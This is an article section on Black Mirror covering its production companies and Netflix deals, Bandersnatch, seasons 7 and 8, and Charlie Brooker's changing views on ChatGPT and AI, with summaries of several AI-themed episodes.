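Some critics find the Netflix seasons softer or more American than the Channel 4 ones, citing their pastel colours, 1980s nostalgia and happier endings. Brooker has said that he set "San Junipero" in California partly to annoy people who were predicting this change. He answered more fully in Glassman (2026), *Charlie Brooker Reveals Black Mirror Will Return*, comparing the programme to a band. The early episodes "were all punk singles", he said, and a season is now more like an album, with room for a ballad or a disco number.

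The criticism fits some episodes much better than others. The season with "San Junipero" also has "Shut Up and Dance", in which hackers blackmail a British teenager, and it is as cruel as any episode Channel 4 showed. "White Christmas", which was shown on Channel 4, starred the American actor Jon Hamm. But viewers who came for the punk singles now have to watch other kinds of episodes to find them. Brooker told Glassman that he had seen every episode of the seventh season at the top of one person's ranking and the bottom of another's, which he took as a sign of health.

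### Bandersnatch

Bandersnatch, which Netflix released in December 2018, is a film whose viewers decide what happens. Stefan, a young programmer in 1984, is turning a novel with branching plots into a computer game. Every few minutes two options appear on screen, and viewers have about ten seconds to pick one. If they do nothing, the software picks for them. The first choice is Stefan's breakfast cereal, but viewers soon have to decide whether he takes drugs and whether he attacks his father.

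The video player records the viewer's choices, so an early one can alter a much later scene. Some routes end quickly. If Stefan accepts a job at the games company, for instance, the game gets a terrible review and the story goes back to let the viewer choose again, with small differences in what the characters seem to remember. The story has several main endings, and most people saw at least one in about an hour and a half. Stefan comes to suspect, correctly, that someone else is controlling him, and on one route the viewer can tell him about Netflix.

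This joke works only because the viewer really is giving the orders. An interactive film also depends on the company that runs its software. Netflix withdrew Bandersnatch in May 2025, when it stopped offering interactive films. An ordinary broadcast or disc could preserve only one path through it at a time.

### The companies

Three production companies have made Black Mirror, and Brooker and Jones worked at or ran all of them.

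| Episodes | First shown | Shown by | Production company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season 1 (3 episodes) | December 2011 | Channel 4 | Zeppotron |
| Season 2 (3) | February 2013 | Channel 4 | Zeppotron |
| "White Christmas" | December 2014 | Channel 4 | House of Tomorrow |
| Season 3 (6) | October 2016 | Netflix | House of Tomorrow |
| Season 4 (6) | December 2017 | Netflix | House of Tomorrow |
| Bandersnatch | December 2018 | Netflix | House of Tomorrow |
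| Season 5 (3) | June 2019 | Netflix | House of Tomorrow |
| Season 6 (5) | June 2023 | Netflix | Broke and Bones |
| Season 7 (6) | April 2025 | Netflix | Broke and Bones |

Endemol owned the rights to the episodes that Zeppotron made. In 2014 Brooker and Jones started House of Tomorrow, a label within the same group. He was creative director and she was managing director (TheWrap, *'Black Mirror' Duo Charlie Brooker, Annabel Jones Exit Production Company*). The group became Endemol Shine after a merger. House of Tomorrow had revenue of £31.2 million in 2018. Endemol Shine owned what the label made, so when Brooker and Jones left in January 2020, they could not take Black Mirror with them. Later that year Banijay, a French television group, bought Endemol Shine and got Black Mirror with it.

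Brooker and Jones founded Broke and Bones in February 2020. That summer Netflix bought a stake in the company and exclusive rights to its new projects. Creamer's *Netflix invests in Charlie Brooker Annabel Jones new indie* described the stake as relatively small, with an option to take full control for about $100 million, and noted that the exclusivity did not cover Black Mirror. VODzilla.co's *Netflix inks major deal with Charlie Brooker and Annabel Jones* added that Netflix could buy the company in stages over five years, an arrangement it had not tried in Britain before. The $100 million was therefore what Netflix might pay for the whole company, although later reports often describe it as an upfront payment.

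This left Netflix with an exclusive deal with the people who made Black Mirror, while Endemol Shine owned the programme. TBI Vision's *Netflix invests in 'Black Mirror' duo's prodco Broke and Bones* called its future "somewhat unclear". In May 2020, during the pandemic, Brooker had told the Radio Times that he wasn't working on new episodes because he doubted that people had the stomach for stories about societies falling apart. He also couldn't have made them without Endemol Shine's permission. Broke and Bones made other things instead, including Death to 2020, a mock documentary about the year.

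The deadlock ended in 2022, when Broke and Bones began casting a sixth season. Broadcast's *Broke and Bones starts casting for Netflix* mentions a reported deal with Banijay Rights, the group's distribution arm, that allowed the programme to return. The terms are not public, but the most likely arrangement is a licence under which Banijay keeps the underlying rights and Netflix pays to have new seasons made.

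On 3 July 2025 Brooker and Jones resigned as directors of Broke and Bones. Deadline, the American trade site, first reported the news on 9 July, and other outlets gave two different accounts based on its report. Popverse's *Netflix loses its Black Mirror creators* said the pair had used "a loophole" to escape their exclusive contract. The Express Tribune's *'Black Mirror' creators Charlie Brooker and Annabel Jones* said the agreement had reached the end of its five-year term, and What's on Netflix's *Has Black Mirror Been Renewed for Season 8?* (2025) likewise described the deal as "now up".

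The official filings fit the second version better. Companies House's *Broke and Bones Ltd*, the firm's entry in the British company register, shows that Brooker and Jones stopped being its registered controllers on 19 June 2020, so a five-year term starting around then would have ended in mid-2025. Endole's *Broke And Bones Ltd*, a commercial copy of the later filings, gives 3 July 2025 as the day they resigned and Netflix, Inc. became the registered controller. A solicitor who is also a director of several other production companies joined the board on 9 July, and the company changed its address two days later. Companies House's *Broke and Bones Productions Limited* shows the same sequence for a sister company.

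The two producers' departure looks planned, because they handed over the company on the day they left. Creamer also reported in July that Netflix had exercised its option to take full control. The filings don't reveal what the contract allowed, so some clause may have let them go a little early. The two sides did not fall out. Within months Netflix had ordered the detective series that became Blackmere, and Creamer named Netflix itself as the production company.

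Netflix mainly bought the right to work with Brooker and Jones. Broke and Bones had nine employees and net assets of £1.49 million at the end of 2024, according to Endole. It had never owned the Black Mirror rights, which stayed with Banijay. The resignations ended the formal exclusivity, which probably matters more to Brooker and Jones's next ideas than to Black Mirror.

### Seasons 7 and 8

The seventh season, released in April 2025, opened with "Common People", in which Amanda (Rashida Jones), a schoolteacher, collapses with a brain tumour. A company called Rivermind offers to copy the damaged part of her brain onto its servers and stream it back to her. The surgery is free, but the subscription costs her and her husband, Mike (Chris O'Dowd), $300 a month.

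At first it works. Then the couple drive out of the coverage area, Amanda shuts down, and they learn that wider coverage requires a new, more expensive plan. She starts sleeping longer because Rivermind is using her brain as spare computing power. She also recites advertisements mid-conversation without knowing it, and loses her job as a result. Mike pays for upgrades by humiliating and hurting himself on a website where strangers send money to watch. In the end Amanda asks him to wait until she isn't aware and then kill her, and he smothers her while she is reciting an advertisement.

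Rivermind makes money by taking away something its customers already had and selling it back as an improvement. Netflix has done something similar. In 2022 it introduced a cheaper plan with advertisements, and it later withdrew its cheapest plan without them. Netflix wasn't Brooker's only target, since he has traced the idea to podcasts whose hosts interrupt accounts of murders to recommend products. He told Glassman that the episode was "vicious as a piece of satire", and that he and Jones had worked hard on the tone of her sales messages. Netflix risked little by showing it, since the viewers who got the joke were already subscribers. It had also accepted a parody of itself in "Joan Is Awful" two years earlier.

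The same season includes the programme's first direct sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity". Another episode, "Bête Noire", is about a woman whose memory no longer matches the facts. Netflix used streaming to give viewers one of two versions of it with different spellings, so people who compared notes afterwards could each be sure they were right. The season brought Black Mirror its first Golden Globe nominations, for the series and for the actors Rashida Jones and Paul Giamatti.

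On 9 January 2026, Brooker confirmed through Netflix that Black Mirror would return "just in time for reality to catch up with it". In August Netflix announced that the eighth season had started production that summer. Cormack (2026) reported in *Black Mirror season 8 gets major production update* that part of the shoot took place in Hope Cove, a village on the Devon coast, where the crew had turned a real hotel into the "Sandcastle Hotel". Barna (2026) reported in *'Black Mirror' Season 8 Has Officially Entered Production, Netflix Confirms* that Brooker is writing with Bisha K. Ali, who co-wrote "Demon 79" with him for the sixth season and created the Marvel series Ms. Marvel.

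Annabel Jones is still an executive producer, along with Jessica Rhoades, Louise Sutton and the two writers, according to MWN Lifestyle's *Black Mirror Season 8 Is Officially in Production* (2026). By late August, Netflix had not announced a cast or the number of episodes. Adam (2026) told German readers in *Black Mirror* that the season was still in production in mid-November and had no release date.

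## What has Brooker said about technology and AI?

Critics have complained for years that Black Mirror is hostile to technology. SlashFilm's *How Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker Really Feels About AI* called the show more pessimistic than the Terminator films. Chen (2023), in *Charlie Brooker on Black Mirror and the ‘powerful advantages’ of AI*, summarized its origins as "what if gadgets were bad?"

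The complaint can hold even if the gadgets aren't evil. Brooker has had more than thirty chances to invent a technology and decide what happens to the people who use it, and most of them end up miserable, disgraced or dead. He can blame each disaster on human weakness, but he also created the characters. Someone who has watched a memory implant wreck a marriage in "The Entire History of You" will probably come away distrusting memory implants, whatever the intended moral.

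Brooker usually says that his subject is people. In most of the stories "it's a weak human who messes things up", he said in The Irish Times' *Charlie Brooker on hitting the reset button in the new Black Mirror* (2023), though he conceded that the episode with the killer robot dogs may not have shown technology at its best. In *Talking Black Mirror and AI with Charlie Brooker at SXSW Sydney*, Johnson quotes him comparing a powerful new technology to an extra limb. It is very useful, but until people learn to control it, they keep knocking things off shelves and, in his words, "punching ourselves in the face".

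He also says that he used to review video games and would hate his job if he hated technology. In an April 2025 interview with the American radio network NPR, published by WBHM as *‘Black Mirror’ creator pulls from reality in dystopian season 7, out now*, he complains that people imagine him as a scowling recluse in a log cabin. He thinks a really good episode features an invention that viewers would like to own. "Eulogy", from the seventh season, is a good example. Its software does only good for a lonely man (Paul Giamatti), letting him walk around inside his old photographs and finally remember the face of a woman he loved.

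Brooker doesn't dislike gadgets, but one can still object that he keeps choosing the worst outcome. He offers an answer in Global Player's *Charlie Brooker on anxiety, AI and Black Mirror* (2025), where he recalled that when the programme began in 2011, "technology was being portrayed in a very positive light", and said he worries more when other people don't seem to be worrying. Black Mirror was a counterweight to that optimism, so it could reasonably be one-sided.

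His claim that technology is a "neutral tool" is harder to accept. In the NPR interview, he said he had bought an Amazon Alexa with a screen and used it as an intercom and photo frame until it began showing advertisements he couldn't turn off. "So I didn't realize I was buying a billboard for my house," he said. The problem came from Amazon, not from how Brooker used the device. Amazon changed what it did after he had paid for it, much as Rivermind does to its customers in "Common People". His account works only if the humans who mess things up include the people who design and sell the product.

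### Three episodes about AI

In "Be Right Back" (2013), Martha (Hayley Atwell) loses her partner, Ash (Domhnall Gleeson), in a road accident. A friend signs her up for software that imitates dead people by studying what they wrote online. Martha is disgusted, but when she discovers she is pregnant, she wants to tell Ash and starts exchanging messages with the imitation. Then she gives it Ash's private emails and videos so that it can talk to her on the phone in his voice, and finally buys it a synthetic body.

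The copy has Ash's jokes and face but lacks the habits he never recorded, and it does whatever Martha tells it to. She takes it to a cliff and orders it to jump. When it prepares to obey, she shouts that the real Ash would have been crying, so it cries. Years later she keeps it in the attic, where her daughter visits it at weekends.

Brooker told Chen that the episode is a parable about why a chatbot can't replace a person. He was speaking with ten years' hindsight, but the description fits. Martha can't have an argument with the software, even though it works about as well as anyone could expect.

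In the comedy "Joan Is Awful" (2023), a manager named Joan, played by Annie Murphy, turns on the streaming service Streamberry and finds a drama about the day she has just had, with Salma Hayek playing her. Joan agreed to this in terms and conditions she didn't read. Streamberry's computer generates the episodes within hours using Hayek's face, which Hayek has licensed to the company. Joan defecates in a church during a wedding so that the digital Hayek will have to do the same, and the real Hayek learns that her contract allows Streamberry to show it.

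The two of them break into Streamberry, where the chief executive is telling a journalist that the company plans a series like this for every subscriber. She says flattering versions did badly in tests because people were more gripped by seeing themselves at their worst. Brooker described the idea to Chen as "hyper-targeted material generated on the fly" for an audience of mainly one person. In the episode, the company uses AI, which has no plans of its own, to make television cheaply enough to produce a humiliating series about each customer.

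Brooker told Johnson that he hurried to make "Joan Is Awful" because he thought he might be competing with real AI-generated shows in two years. Filming finished in about October 2022 (Roberts and Dunn, *Charlie Brooker says AI in Black Mirror could be used in ‘terrifying’*), before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT that November. When Netflix released the episode in June 2023, Hollywood's writers were on strike, partly over AI, and the actors joined them a month later. Brooker called the timing "surreal", according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting industry site.

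"Plaything" (2025) draws on Brooker's past. Its hero, Cameron Walker, reviews games for PC Zone in 1994, the year Brooker began writing for it. He gets an early look at Thronglets, whose creator insists that it isn't a game and that its small yellow creatures are alive. Cameron steals a copy, takes LSD and comes to believe that he understands the creatures' singing. When an acquaintance tortures and kills some of them for fun, Cameron murders him, then spends forty years building better computers for the creatures.

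In 2034 the police arrest Cameron, now played by Peter Capaldi, for shoplifting and connect him with the murder, as he wanted. He holds a drawing up to a camera in the interview room, and the code in it lets the creatures into the state's central computer. They send a signal that will supposedly join them to human minds and end human violence. Everyone except Cameron collapses, and the episode ends before anybody wakes up.

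Human cruelty starts the trouble in "Plaything", which fits Brooker's account of the programme. But the Thronglets are not a neutral tool, because they want to survive and spread, and the viewer can't tell whether Cameron has saved the world or surrendered it to them. Netflix released a Thronglets game on the same day as the episode to advertise the season.

### The ChatGPT remark

In early June 2023, the film magazine Empire published Brooker's first widely reported comments on ChatGPT. He had typed "generate Black Mirror episode" and got something that "at first glance, reads plausibly, but on second glance, is shit". He thought it had looked up the synopses of existing episodes and mushed them together, and he compared it to Mike Yarwood, a television impressionist of the 1970s. ChatGPT produced text from patterns in the enormous amount of writing it had been trained on, rather than looking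 anything up, but that writing doubtless included many of those synopses, so he was probably right about the result.

Other outlets rewrote the remark within days. TheWrap's *‘Black Mirror’ Creator Says ChatGPT Wrote a ‘S—‘ Episode* made clear in the rest of its headline that this was a test, but Fortune (2023) wrote that Brooker had "tried to enlist the technology to assist him with his work". When Chen interviewed him for the magazine Dazed that month, nearly all the recent search results for a Brooker interview were articles about this quotation.

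Brooker was exasperated by the claim that he had used ChatGPT to write an episode. "That didn't happen!" he told Chen. The sixth season had finished shooting before the chatbot came out, and he had only been playing with it. He had also asked it to describe an onion in the style of Philomena Cunk and found that it couldn't tell jokes. He suspected that ChatGPT could have written many of the articles about him.

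The experiment could not have guided the writing of the sixth season, because the scripts already existed. Empire suggested that it had taught Brooker what to avoid, and TheWrap applied that lesson to the season. Brooker had told Empire he was tired of writing episodes in which somebody discovers "I was inside a computer the whole time!", but the season opens with "Joan Is Awful", in which Joan makes that discovery.

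Brooker was judging an early chatbot in June 2023, about six months after its release. His verdict was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't show what AI can write now.

In the same conversation with Chen, he was friendlier to AI as a tool. He said Photoshop had not replaced artists, and he could see AI being similarly useful to writers if it stayed in their hands. He feared that an executive would ask a machine for ten superheroes, get something like Crab-Man, a man bitten by an angry radioactive crab, and hire a human "like a handyman for the day" to make the script usable.

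This worry is more about pay and status than talent. A writer who fixes somebody else's draft usually earns less than one who starts from nothing, and may have to share the credit. The Writers Guild of America won some protection that September, when the studios agreed that AI-generated text would not count as source material. Brooker had joined the guild's picket line during the strike, according to The Latch's *Charlie Brooker’s Ideas About the Future of AI*.

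### From bored to worried

Brooker retold the ChatGPT story in October 2023 at SXSW Sydney, a technology and culture festival. This time he admitted that the opening sentences had given him "a cold spike of fear" before he got bored, Uproxx reported. He told Johnson that a writer might use a chatbot to find out what a Victorian chimney sweep ate for breakfast.

He was less certain when speaking to The Latch. He hoped that people brought some "alchemy" to creative work that software couldn't copy, but added, "but I could well be wrong". He imagined that in ten years a headset would continuously generate a film from the wearer's thoughts and pulse, and he thought writers would have no role in making it.

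In 2023 Brooker told The Irish Times, with his fingers crossed, that ChatGPT would probably never replace human writers. By April 2025, when he was promoting the seventh season of Black Mirror, AI had become his greatest concern, according to Global Player's account of his appearance on the podcast The News Agents. He called ChatGPT a "24 hour free version of me" that anybody could boss around. He didn't think such tools were better than him yet, but said, "I think they might be soon".

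That was a partial concession, because his argument could no longer rely on the machine's writing being bad. He has since argued that art is one person trying to communicate with others, and that a script without a human author is something different, however good it is. SlashFilm quotes him telling the Associated Press that removing the human leaves "synthetic material", which he didn't think "would fly" with audiences.

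This prediction about what viewers will want depends on their knowing who wrote what they are watching. Brooker's other great fear in 2025 was that people would be unable to tell what was real. He told The News Agents that this would be "terrifying", and that he didn't know how a society could solve its problems without agreeing on what they were. An audience that can't spot a fake video may not spot a machine's script either. People may still prefer human work when it is labelled, as they do with handmade furniture, but most people own factory-made furniture.

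That year, Brooker also told Awards Focus that AI could be hugely beneficial in medicine and other kinds of analysis. He mentioned the monks who copied Bibles by hand until the printing press put them out of work, but said that this "feels different".

At the Edinburgh TV Festival in August 2025, Brooker described a more immediate danger, crediting the idea to "a much cleverer writer than me" (DeArmitt, *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker isn't worried about AI taking writers' jobs*). Executives already send writers notes, meaning comments and requests for changes. In future, they might feed a script into a program, watch a rough video of it and send notes on that. He imagined one saying, "Maybe lose the bit with the pig," and asking, "Why does everyone have eight fingers?"

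The pig is presumably the one in "The National Anthem", a story that depends on actors playing a ridiculous premise with complete conviction, so a crude preview would be a poor guide to it. Unfinished work can mislead even Brooker, who told Awards Focus that early edits of "USS Callister: Into Infinity" replaced the climax with black cards describing what would happen, and that its scale surprised him once the effects were done. He has wondered, though, whether executives would protect the existing system because they like their jobs too.

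Brooker's most detailed comments on AI date from 2023 and 2025. His January 2026 conversation with Glassman about the programme's return was about actors, rankings and detective stories. In November 2026, *Philomena Cunk future teased by Charlie Brooker* (Craig, 2026) reported that he had joked about the world's stupidity supplying Cunk with material. Cunk on Cinema also has jokes about bad AI videos. That autumn, the BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, called a 50-minute AI-generated episode of Doctor Who "pretty good" (Hibbs, 2026, *Russell T Davies responds after BBC director-general claims AI Doctor Who episode*). Davies, who used to run Doctor Who, called Brittin's comments "clumsy" (C21Media, 2026, *Russell T Davies rebukes BBC chief Matt Brittin for ‘clumsy’ comments*).

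### Regulation and AI safety

NPR asked Brooker whether he wanted Black Mirror to change how governments regulate technology, particularly AI. "I'm not trying to sort of influence policy," he replied, describing the programme as "more me worrying in what I hope is an entertaining way". He does not propose a way to regulate AI in any of these interviews.

In Sydney, Brooker came closest to proposing a policy. If AI destroyed enough jobs, he told The Latch, "I would have thought we'd have to have universal basic income", a regular payment from the state to everybody. He immediately added that people would also need meaningful work, but he couldn't see where it would come from and suggested harvesting turnips.

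Brooker also doesn't discuss AI safety in the sense of keeping very capable systems under human control. "Plaything" comes close to the subject, but its ending is open, so it can't be taken as his opinion. In April 2025, Interview's *Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker on Drones, Rabbit Holes, and Broligarchy* asked for his instant reactions to a list of topics, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He asked whether that was the moment when everybody becomes obsolete within an afternoon. "Maybe that would be better than what's happening now," he said. "I don't know." He said he didn't know much about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was also on the list.
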